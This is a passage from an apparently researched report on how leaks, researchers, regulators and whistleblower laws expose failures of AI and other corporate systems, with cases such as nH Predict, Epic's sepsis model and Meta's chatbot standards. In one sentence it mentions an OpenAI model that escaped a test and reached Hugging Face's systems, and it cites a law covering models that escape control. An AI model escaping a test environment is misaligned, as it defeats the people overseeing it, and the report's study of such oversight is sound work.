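Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not give nH Predict's error rate, because the model also makes predictions for patients whose care the insurer pays for in full. To measure its accuracy, a researcher would have to compare the predictions for all patients with how long they actually needed care, and decide how many days' difference counts as an error.

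The complaint also overstated what the leaked documents showed. It alleges that employees were told not to deviate from the prediction and that the model "wholly" determined coverage, but the 1% target put pressure on individual decisions without dictating each one.

The number spread anyway. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes posts marked "BREAKING" that presented the 90% error rate as news in September 2026, almost three years after the complaint. By then a judge had ordered UnitedHealth to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Those records could provide a real error rate, if the company ever calculated one.

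### The forged food delivery leak

The lawyers' 90% figure started from real appeals, but the "desperation score" that an anonymous Reddit user described in January 2026 was invented. The user claimed that a food delivery company gave its worst-paid orders to the drivers who seemed most in need of money, and that it slowed down ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster. According to Platformer, a screenshot of the post drew more than 36 million views on X.

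Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive said he would fire anyone who thought such a practice was acceptable. Another executive told Axios that the company wanted anyone reading about a platform like DoorDash to know that the claims were not about DoorDash.

Casey Newton, who runs Platformer, contacted the user and got a reply within nine minutes. When he asked for proof of identity, the user sent a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden. The next morning an 18-page paper arrived, full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" on every page. Newton admits the paper fooled him at first, partly because he lacked the technical knowledge to see it was nonsense.

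The paper supported the post suspiciously well. It was supposed to describe the design of a pay algorithm, but it also backed up the user's unrelated accusations, including one about evading regulators, and proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying. The user could not suggest any colleague for Newton to speak to, told him that other reporters also had the document, and made spelling mistakes that did not appear in the original post.

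Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect SynthID, the invisible watermark in images made with Google's tools. According to Gemini, Google AI had generated or edited most or all of the image. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted the account.

A former engineer at a ride-hailing company found technical mistakes in the paper and told Newton that companies don't put sinister plans in writing. Meta was an exception when it wrote that its bots could flirt with children, but that permission took up only a few lines of a rulebook of more than 200 pages, most of which nobody has found newsworthy. Damaging passages in genuine documents tend to be surrounded by dull ones, whereas the forger put something shocking into almost every part of the story.

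### How reporters check a document

Forged leaks are much older than AI. In 2004 the American television programme *60 Minutes* based a report about President George W. Bush's military service on forged documents. In 2017 Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign and mixed fakes in with real ones, which made the fakes more believable.

AI has mainly made forgery easier. Newton writes that for most of his career, an 18-page technical paper would have seemed credible because it would have taken so long to fake. A forger can now produce one in minutes, so a professional appearance is weaker evidence that a document is genuine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newsroom receives ten genuine documents and one convincing forgery a year. A document that looks right then has about a 91% chance of being genuine. If the number of forgeries rises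 to 30 and the number of genuine documents stays the same, the chance falls to 25%.

Software that detects AI-generated material can help show that a leaked document is fake, but not that it is genuine. A Google watermark was strong evidence that the badge was fake, but finding no watermark would have proved little, because the forger could have used another company's model or an ordinary image editor.

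The most useful checks compare a document with something a forger doesn't control. A reporter can ask the source for a verifiable identity, find a second person who has seen the file, or call people named in it. Handelsblatt checked the Tesla Files by asking dozens of customers and employees about their own entries. To pass this check, a forger would have had to know what each of them had complained about or earned.

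Such spot checks are better at catching widespread forgery than at catching a single planted page. If 5% of the entries in a large file are fake, a reporter who checks 30 at random has about a 79% chance of finding at least one. If only one page in thousands is fake, she will almost certainly miss it. The page the story depends on therefore needs to be confirmed separately, even if everything around it is real.

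Asking the company for comment is often the best test of a leaked document, because the company can check it against its own files. A denial is harder to interpret than a confirmation, since the company may be lying or the spokesperson may not know, and AI makes it easier to dismiss a real document as a fake. When a company denies a document, reporters can ask what exactly is wrong with the document.

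These checks take time. Newton exposed the badge in about a day because the forger had been careless, but Handelsblatt needed about six months to check the Tesla Files. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes a newsletter about digital deception, told Newton that made-up stories take reporters' time away from real leads.

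## How soon do leaks arrive?

A completely accurate leak can still come too late to help anyone. Handelsblatt spent six months checking the Tesla Files, but that was only a small part of the delay before they became public. The engineer's presentation on unintended braking and acceleration was already five years old when the newspaper described it.

Four dates help measure the delay. The first internal record is the earliest dated document known to describe the problem. The first known harm is the earliest dated injury or loss that evidence connects with it. Publication is when the public could first read about the leaked material. The first official finding is the first conclusion about the problem by a court, regulator or other public body, so opening an investigation doesn't count. The disclosure lag runs from the first internal record to publication.

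In the table, "unknown" means the event probably happened but has no public date, and "none known" means it may never have happened.

| Case | First internal record | First known harm | Publication | First official finding | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson slides | June 2017 | None known | July 2018 | None known | 13 months |
| nH Predict | 2021 (staff complaints) | June 2019 | March 2023 (first story); July 2023 (complaints) | April 2022, on wrongful denials in general; none known on the algorithm | 18 to 30 months, to July 2023 |
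| Facebook Files (Instagram and teenagers) | 2019 | November 2017 | September 2021 | September 2022 | 20 to 32 months |
| Meta's chatbot standards | Unknown | Unknown | August 2025 | August 2026 | Unknown |
| Uber email | 13 March 2018 | 18 March 2018 (a death) | 10 December 2018 | May 2018 on the facts; November 2019 on safety culture | 9 months |
| Tesla Files | 2015 (complaints); May 2018 (presentation) | Unknown | May 2023 | 2021, on sudden acceleration (driver error); none known on phantom braking | 5 years from the presentation |
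| OpenAI's testing times | Unknown | None known | April 2025 | None known | Unknown |

Several of these dates depend on which document counts as the first record. NaviHealth's staff complained in 2021 that reviewers were cutting off sick patients, but the script that told them to ask "Why would this patient be any different?" dates from soon after UnitedHealth bought the company in May 2020, according to STAT's stories reprinted in Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The script records the practice but doesn't describe it as a problem. If it counted as the first record, the lag until STAT published it in November 2023 would be up to 42 months.

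In the Instagram case, the harm is the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell in 2017, and the finding is a London coroner's conclusion in 2022 that online content, some of it on Instagram, had contributed to her death. An official finding about what Meta knew took until March 2026, four and a half years after the leak. That month, the New Mexico jury decided that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, Newsday (2026) reported.

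The date of Meta's chatbot standards is not public, but staff were worried about romantic bots well before Reuters saw the document. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to build romantic bots that played under-18s for adult users, according to Reuters. That problem is related to letting a bot flirt with a child, but it is not the same.

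### Two lags worked out

Andrew Norden gave the first of his two Watson presentations in June 2017, and STAT described them in late July 2018, about 13 months later. That delay is measured from when Norden told IBM's managers about customers' complaints, so the delay from the first complaint was probably longer. Nobody can say how much the delay mattered, because there is no record of harm to a patient and IBM may have fixed Watson's advice in the meantime.

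The dates are much more exact for Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives. He sent it on 13 March 2018, five days before an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. The Information published the email on Monday, 10 December, a date that SiliconANGLE confirms. The lag was 272 days, 267 of them after her death.

Federal investigators published the facts of the crash sooner. Their preliminary report, which disclosed the disabled braking, came out on 24 May 2018, 200 days before the email was published, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). The report did not give a cause. The investigators' conclusions about Uber's safety culture came in November 2019, 11 months after readers saw Miller's warning.

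A faster leak probably would not have saved Herzberg, because a reporter would have had to receive the email, check it and publish it, and someone would have had to act on the story, all within five days. Uber, however, had plenty of time to act. It kept 40 test cars in Tempe, according to the NTSB, and could have parked them all on the afternoon the email arrived.

### How fast were officials?

STAT published its first story about nH Predict on 13 March 2023. The Senate subcommittee opened its inquiry 65 days later but did not publish its report until 17 October 2024, 19 months after the story. The inspector general published figures on nursing home admissions in June 2026, 39 months after the story. Those figures cover requests from June 2024, so they were already two years old. The Senate's data stopped at the end of 2022, so they were almost as old when its report appeared.

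These comparisons slightly favor the journalists because they count from the day the journalists published. Frances Walter lost her coverage in June 2019. The inspector general's earlier review, which found that insurers were refusing care they should have covered, came out 34 months later, on 27 April 2022, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024). STAT's story came out 45 months after Walter lost coverage. The inspector general had also examined the subject in 2015 and 2018, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Officials therefore reported the wrongful denials before the leak, but the algorithm's role after it.

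Judges were faster still for a few patients. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, entered a Wisconsin nursing home on 3 August 2020. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying shortly after that, when she still could not put weight on the leg. On 25 November, less than four months after she entered the home, a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for her whole stay, which had cost almost $40,000. The ruling applied only to her bill and gave other patients no information about the software.

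An official finding may not change anything soon, either. In October 2024 the Senate staff recommended that Medicare's administrators collect figures on denials for each type of care. Twenty months later, the inspector general was still recommending much the same thing.

### Why the average lag is too short

The lag can be estimated for five of the seven cases. It averages a little over two years, if records dated only by year are placed at midyear and Tesla's lag is counted from the 2018 presentation. This almost certainly underestimates how long serious problems stay hidden, because the average leaves out problems that never leak.

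Suppose a company records ten serious problems on the same day. Over the next five years four of them leak, after 6, 12, 18 and 36 months. Newspaper readers know only about those four, whose average lag is 18 months. The other six are still hidden after 60 months. Even if all six leaked the next day, the average for the ten would be (6 + 12 + 18 + 36 + 6 × 60) / 10, or about 43 months. If any of them never leaks, there is no finite average.

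Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which estimates what share of the group is still alive after each length of time instead of averaging the cases that have ended. It can also use cases followed only briefly. Suppose three of the six hidden problems are only 10 months old. They count as hidden up to month 10 and then leave the calculation, since nobody knows what happens next.

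| Month of leak | Problems hidden and still being followed just before | Fraction that stays hidden | Estimated share still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 12 | 6 | 5/6 | 75% |
| 18 | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 36 | 4 | 3/4 | 45% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the new fraction. For example, 75% is 90% × 5/6. The share still hidden first falls below half at month 36, so the typical lag is twice the 18 months that newspaper readers would calculate. The estimate assumes the three newer problems will leak at about the same pace as the older ones did.

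Outsiders can't do this calculation for real leaks, because they don't know which problems are still hidden. Their list includes only problems that have already leaked, which also makes recent problems seem to leak faster than they do. A problem that a company recorded in January 2025 can appear on a list made in December 2026 only if it leaked within 23 months, and slower leaks from the same year are still to come.

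Two documents that never leaked but came out by other routes give some idea of what the table is missing. In May 2019, CVS calculated what it had saved by denying inpatient care. The public learned of the calculation 65 months later, and only because the Senate had asked for the company's records. That lag is longer than any in the table except Tesla's, if Tesla's is counted from the first complaints. Sinha's message about romantic bots became public after two years, through a lawsuit.

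### Preventing harm or recording it

A leak can prevent only the harm that would have happened after someone responded to it. The response time therefore matters as much as the delay before the leak, and it varies greatly depending on what the company would have to give up.

Meta changed its chatbot standards in less than two weeks. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story of 14 August, says that Reuters had sent its questions earlier that month. Meta had therefore removed the passages about flirting with children before the public knew they existed. Deleting them took almost no work, and no executive wanted to defend them.

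Changing who could use the bots took longer. US Senator Markey had asked Meta in September 2023 to keep minors off its chatbots. He asked again 25 days after the Reuters story and also requested a copy of the standards (Markey, 2025). Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, five months after the leak and 28 months after the senator's first letter. The New Mexico trial was due to begin the following month, so the leak may not have been the main reason. Meta also had more to lose by removing access than by changing its rulebook. Nick Clegg, then its head of global policy, had worried in an email that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

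A new rule doesn't guarantee that a bot will follow it, either. Damon McCoy, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, cited Meta's own tests, in which its chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. That figure is the worst result rather than an average, but it suggests that removing a bad permission is easier than getting chatbots to comply with the change.

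NaviHealth's practice was much harder to change because it was what the company sold. It offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share the savings with the insurer. UnitedHealth paid $2.5 billion for the business in 2020. A 2022 paper by its executives put the average saving at more than 20% per episode of care, and STAT estimated that UnitedHealth saved several hundred million dollars a year. Managers could have dropped the 1% target in a day, but the company would have had the same financial reason to shorten stays.

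Events after the first story fit this. Internal figures show that managers were still measuring staff against the target in the summer of 2023. In October, after two of STAT's stories had appeared, a 69-year-old Californian with UnitedHealth coverage went home against her family's wishes, although she still needed a feeding tube for 15 hours a day. HHS OIG found that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024, while insurers that handled the requests themselves refused 11%. It also found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. These figures cover admissions, not lengths of stay, and naviHealth's patients may have differed from the others. But nothing in the figures suggests that 15 months of bad publicity had made the company more generous.

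Some of the harm happened during the delay. In July 2022, about a year after naviHealth's staff had complained and eight months before the first story, the company stopped paying for the care of Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery. He came home with a fever, could not recognise his wife the next morning, and spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. Nobody has shown that the early discharge caused the infection or that an earlier leak would have kept him in the nursing home. But his family had won two appeals before losing a third, and evidence that naviHealth's staff shared their doubts might have helped with that one.

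A late leak can still affect a pending decision. When Miller's email appeared, Uber was waiting for permission from Pennsylvania's transport department to resume road tests, so officials could read his warning before they answered. Early leaks can also fail, as when the story about OpenAI's shorter safety tests came out before the company released o3 but no authority could order a delay.

When a company won't change and officials are slow, a leak may be most useful to the people the system affects. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin, often found the algorithm's report on a client only after she had filed a legal complaint. Since March 2023, patients whose payments stop on the predicted day have at least been able to learn that a prediction was made and request it when they appeal.

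## Which failures do leaks miss?

The documents about nH Predict leaked because staff at naviHealth noticed that seriously ill people were losing their coverage and complained in writing, and because someone with access to the messages objected strongly enough to show them to outsiders and found reporters who already understood Medicare. If any of these things had not happened, the 1% target would probably have stayed inside the company.

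A failure can leak only if it meets all five conditions. If half the failures that reach each condition meet it, only one in 32 leaks. If four in five meet it, about a third leak. Nobody knows the real rates, and the conditions aren't independent, since a problem that angers staff is often one that reporters want to write about. Still, even when most failures that reach each condition meet it, leaks can have low coverage, meaning that they reveal only a small share of all serious failures.

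### What each filter removes

For a leak to expose a failure, somebody must first notice it. People notice events, such as a car that brakes for no reason, far more easily than error rates. A doctor who gets one bad recommendation can't tell whether the software is wrong for one patient in a thousand or one in five. Some errors are also hard to notice because nothing happens, as when a warning fails to sound. The developer's staff may know even less than the doctor, because the hospital holds the records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

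Staff can also see that something is wrong without knowing the cause. The published parts of Robbie Miller's email to Uber's executives don't mention the software's trouble tracking pedestrians, which investigators worked out by reconstructing the crash.

Leaks depend on written records, so they miss what a company never measured, such as how many children were harmed in Meta's virtual reality. Facebook surveyed its users constantly, so there was a great deal to leak. A company that never surveyed its users would have looked much better in the press, regardless of how its product affected them.

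Even a well-documented failure won't leak if nobody inside the company objects to it, and people rarely risk their jobs over something that everyone in their industry does. Leakers' objections also shape what they disclose. Several former naviHealth employees objected only to how managers applied the algorithm, so the leaks contain a lot about targets and very little about whether the predictions were accurate.

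The person who objects must then have access to the evidence, which is often split between organisations. For example, a nurse sees a hospital's alerts but not the developer's tests, and the engineer who sees those tests may never hear what happened on the ward. Either could tell a reporter about a concern, but perhaps without enough evidence for a story.

Finally, a reporter has to want the story. IBM, Facebook, Uber and Tesla were famous before anyone leaked their documents. A firm of 40 people that sells software to rural clinics could have a worse product and never interest a national newspaper. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found 11 frauds that daily news outlets had exposed, ten of them published by the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times. The paper concluded that the media can't be expected to monitor smaller companies or more technical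 violations.

### What researchers and users found instead

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, kills many hospital patients, but early treatment can save lives. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's records software. In 2018, Epic released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

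Their main measure was the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random scores would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, yet missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model was learning to predict cases that doctors had already recognised. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was less useful to patients. Jercich reported in *Research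 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

It is hard to see who could have leaked this failure. Epic's figures were good by its own definition, so its staff may have had no bad result to copy. Nurses at Michigan noticed that the model raised too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. But a missed case produces no alert for nurses to notice. Finding the missed cases required comparing thousands of scores with thousands of diagnoses, and the hospital already had both.

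Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in four health systems, where it scored 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old one. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, most alerts were still false, with 74% to 87% of flagged patients not developing sepsis. The researchers also reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Making a failure public doesn't guarantee that customers will act on it, whoever found it.

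Ziad Obermeyer, the physician who later commented on nH Predict, helped find a fault that was even less likely to leak. It was in a widely used software product that helps hospitals and insurers choose patients with complicated illnesses for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

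The designers had trained the software to predict the cost of a patient's care, which they treated as a measure of need. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), Mullainathan, an economist on the team, blamed "a subtle engineering choice" and believed that the manufacturer "had no intention of producing biased results". Predicting cost was common practice in the industry, so an employee could have read the whole specification and found nothing to object to.

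The researchers could identify the cause because they had the software's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. But their study did not name the product or its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Patients therefore couldn't find out from the study whether their own hospital used the software. The researchers worked with the developer on a remedy, which may have fixed the fault faster than a public dispute would have. A leaked document would probably have named the company, though it might not have explained the bias.

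Anyone on X could see Grok's sexualised images, so finding them required neither an insider nor hospital records. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that there were three million by extrapolating from a sample. Images of children made up less than 1% of the total, so that part of the estimate must rest on far fewer examples.

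Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, could fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue if it finds that X broke the law, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

Outsiders can also repeat this kind of check after a company promises to improve. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes an investigation that did so in June.

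Users report only what they see and want to report. Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence were private, and she had no reason to complain about them. The public learned of OpenAI's decision not to call the police only because insiders disclosed it.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's list

A count of disclosures can be mistaken for a count of failures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) identified more than 70 cases of whistleblowing at leading AI and technology companies and has published 22 of them. Six involve named people. The other 16 are anonymous disclosures that AIWI classed as related to AI safety, from a group of 30 anonymous cases it selected from March 2025 to February 2026. According to AIWI's summary, six of the 16 concern OpenAI and five concern xAI, but its list contains seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic.

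Many of the cases are not about a fault in an AI system, so OpenAI's place at the top of the list does not show that it is the least safe of the four companies. One case is about delays to Stargate, OpenAI's plan for $500 billion of computing infrastructure, and another is about the departure of half of xAI's founders. Only four are mainly about harmful output from a product the public could use: three about xAI's Grok and one about Meta's chatbots. If only those four count as failures, OpenAI drops to the bottom of the list, tied with Anthropic. Even xAI's three may be too many, because two of them describe overlapping problems with sexual material.

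A better definition wouldn't make the ranking reliable, because the share of failures that leak differs between companies. Suppose one company has 20 serious failures and a tenth of them leak, while another has four and half of them leak. Each would appear on the list twice. The share that leaks probably depends on how many employees a company has, how many have left unhappy and how closely reporters follow it. None of the 16 cases is about Google DeepMind. That could mean that it behaves well, that its staff are loyal or that its security team is good, and the list doesn't show which.

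AIWI also has an interest in the subject, which it openly states. It supports insiders and has called for stronger legal protection for them, so it benefits if disclosures appear common and effective. It also states that it worked from public information and did not ask the companies for their side, but invited the named whistleblowers to review and endorse their case studies.

The method probably favours success stories too. AIWI says all six named cases had some effect on the company, but an insider whom everybody ignored would be less likely to appear in the news reports it searched. Some of the effects it lists are doubtful, including the Tesla recall. The collection is much more useful for finding cases to examine than for counting them.

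### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch and seeing what share is marked. This method, called capture–recapture, can in principle also estimate the number of failures, with two channels of discovery in place of the two catches.

Suppose that in one year leaks reveal 12 serious failures, regulators find 10, and four failures are on both lists. Leaks therefore revealed four of the regulators' ten, or 40%. If leaks also revealed 40% of all serious failures, the total is 12 / 0.4 = 30. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different failures, so an estimated 12 are on neither list. In general, if one list has *a* failures, the other has *b*, and *m* are on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.

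With numbers this small, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 40 if the two lists shared three failures instead of four, and 24 if they shared five.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes the channels work independently, but regulators often open investigations because of leaks they read about in the press. Suppose the true total is 30, but regulators follow up so many published stories that eight of their ten failures are also among the 12 on the journalists' list. The estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists contain 14 different failures, so only one appears to be missing, when 16 actually are.

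The same thing can happen even if reporters and regulators never communicate. Suppose 15 of the 30 failures are at famous companies and 15 are at obscure ones, and both reporters and regulators look only at the famous ones. If leaks reveal 12 of those 15 failures and regulators find ten, about eight would be on both lists by chance alone, which again gives an estimate of 15. That estimate is correct for the famous companies but omits every failure at the obscure ones.

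Dependence can also push the estimate up. If insiders who go to a regulator tend not to go to a reporter, the lists will share fewer failures than they would by chance. An overlap of two failures gives an estimate of 60, twice the true number.

Two lists aren't enough to tell which of these problems is present. A third list, perhaps of failures that academic researchers found, would help show whether two of the channels overlap suspiciously often, but it wouldn't account for failures that none of the three could detect.

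With real cases, somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same failure. Government inspectors found that Medicare Advantage insurers were wrongly refusing care, and leaked documents showed that naviHealth was pressing staff to shorten nursing home stays. The overlap is larger if these count as one failure than if they count as two. Regulators also took up many of the best-known leaks about AI after reading about them, so a calculation based on those cases would almost certainly underestimate the number of hidden failures.

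### What corporate fraud suggests

Economists have better data on fraud. Dyck and colleagues collected 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from lawsuits that investors filed between 1996 and 2004. The frauds are "alleged" because most of the companies settled without admitting anything. The economists read about 800 news items per case to find out who had exposed each one. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower.

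In 64 cases the fraud came out through the company's own management or controls. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors about 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Financial analysts and investors betting on a fall in the share price accounted for much of the rest. Giving more weight to cases with larger penalties raised the media's share to 24%, which fits the idea that reporters go after big stories.

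These figures have no separate category for leaks. Some employees went to the authorities instead of the press, and some newspaper stories may have begun with a secret tip from an insider. If every newspaper story had begun that way, employees would have been behind about 30% of the 152 cases, and anyone relying on insiders alone would still have missed most of the frauds that eventually came out.

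The share of frauds each group exposes also changes with incentives. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Auditors had much less to gain, and half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% when the fraud came out another way. Yet the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron scandal and a tightening of auditing standards, so an official channel that performs badly can improve.

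None of this shows how many frauds went undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large public companies had used Andersen and needed a new auditor after the scandal. Reporters, investors and the new auditors examined these companies unusually closely. The paper counts frauds at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, including only frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

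Using Andersen's former clients to estimate how much fraud goes undetected requires assuming that they were no more dishonest than other companies and that the extra scrutiny they received exposed all of their frauds. Suppose 3% of them were found to have committed fraud, compared with 1% of other companies. Under both assumptions, ordinary scrutiny would have caught only a third of the fraud at those other companies.

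The actual estimate was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. The economists tested the first assumption with eight measures of misconduct from before the collapse. After adjusting for size and industry, they found that Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. The second assumption is probably false, because some frauds will have escaped even this scrutiny, so the true detection rate is probably below a third.

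The economists also estimated that 29% of securities fraud came to light at small companies, compared with 47% at large ones. But this measure depends on investors' lawsuits, and lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much. On two accounting measures, the estimates for small companies were no lower than those for large ones. The evidence that more misconduct stays hidden at small companies is therefore weaker than the gap in securities fraud suggests.

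The one-third figure doesn't carry over to AI failures. Fraud involves deception, so at least one person inside the company usually knows about it, whereas the health-risk software could be biased without anyone at its developer knowing. Investors also sue almost automatically when a large company's share price collapses, so economists have a fairly complete list of the big frauds that came out. There is no such list for AI failures. These differences suggest that an even larger share of AI failures stays hidden. But some AI failures are much easier to detect than fraud, because millions of people can see what a chatbot writes, while hardly anyone outside a company can see its accounts.

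A real estimate for AI would require an event like Andersen's collapse, one that suddenly brought a group of AI systems under close scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their quality. A health authority could create those conditions deliberately by choosing 100 hospitals at random and testing every prediction model they use against their patients' records. It could then compare the faults it found with those already known at the other hospitals.

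## Can protected whistleblowing replace leaks?

Testing prediction models at randomly chosen hospitals would uncover faults that no employee had noticed, but it would not show what the developers' managers knew about those faults. Insiders can disclose that without leaking it if the law lets them report to an official and bars their employer from punishing them. How well this works depends on which concerns the law covers and what the official can do about them.

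### Dangers that break no law

Many whistleblower laws, including California's general law covering employees in every industry, protect people only if they report that someone has broken the law. Under California's general law alone, an engineer who told an official that a new AI model could help someone build a weapon would be protected only if she had reasonable cause to believe her company was breaking a law or regulation.

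US federal law has a similar gap. Government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law, but private employees usually aren't (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* gives the example of the OpenAI model that escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned the government.

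One way around the gap is to report a safety concern as a securities violation. Staff can seek protection under Dodd-Frank, the 2010 finance law, if a company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission breaks securities law in how it uses or markets its technology, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Frances Haugen's lawyers similarly told the commission that Facebook had misled investors. But this approach doesn't help an insider whose company has been frank with investors about a danger and done nothing about it.

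Lawmakers can directly protect people who warn about serious dangers, or they can make it illegal to neglect those dangers, so that ordinary whistleblower laws apply. California and the European Union have each done some of this.

### The laws in December 2026

| Law or channel | Status | Who is covered | Which concerns count | Who receives the report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees, but not contractors. Unclear for former staff | Breaches of the law. For some safety staff, catastrophic risks too | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | Damages and court orders. Fines of up to $10,000 |
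| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU AI Office. The public in limited cases | National courts decide. The employer must justify a dismissal |
| EU AI Office's reporting tool | Open since November 2025 | Anyone with a professional link to the company, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and some other dangers | The AI Office | None of its own, only confidentiality |
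| New York's RAISE Act and general labour law | RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. The labour law is in force | Under the labour law, current and former staff and contractors | Breaches of the law, and substantial dangers to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former staff and contractors | Breaches of federal law, neglected dangers, weak security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

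According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 lets any employee report a breach of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework. But it lets only staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. That phrase is unclear, and might cover everyone who works on information security or just a few members of a safety team.

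A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways: the model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Under these conditions, the OpenAI employees who wanted to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar could not have relied on this part of the law, because she was one person planning a shooting, and she killed eight people.

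The right to report breaches is broader, but companies write the frameworks they must follow. If OpenAI promised six months of testing in its framework, an employee could report a one-week test as a breach, but if it promised only "adequate" testing, she would have to argue that one week wasn't adequate.

Late changes weakened SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, they removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law's other rules from $10 million to $1 million. Frontier companies often hire contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to find it. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either. Winshell (2025) called the result an "illusion" in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which seems too harsh because employees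 gained a right to report some dangers that break no law.

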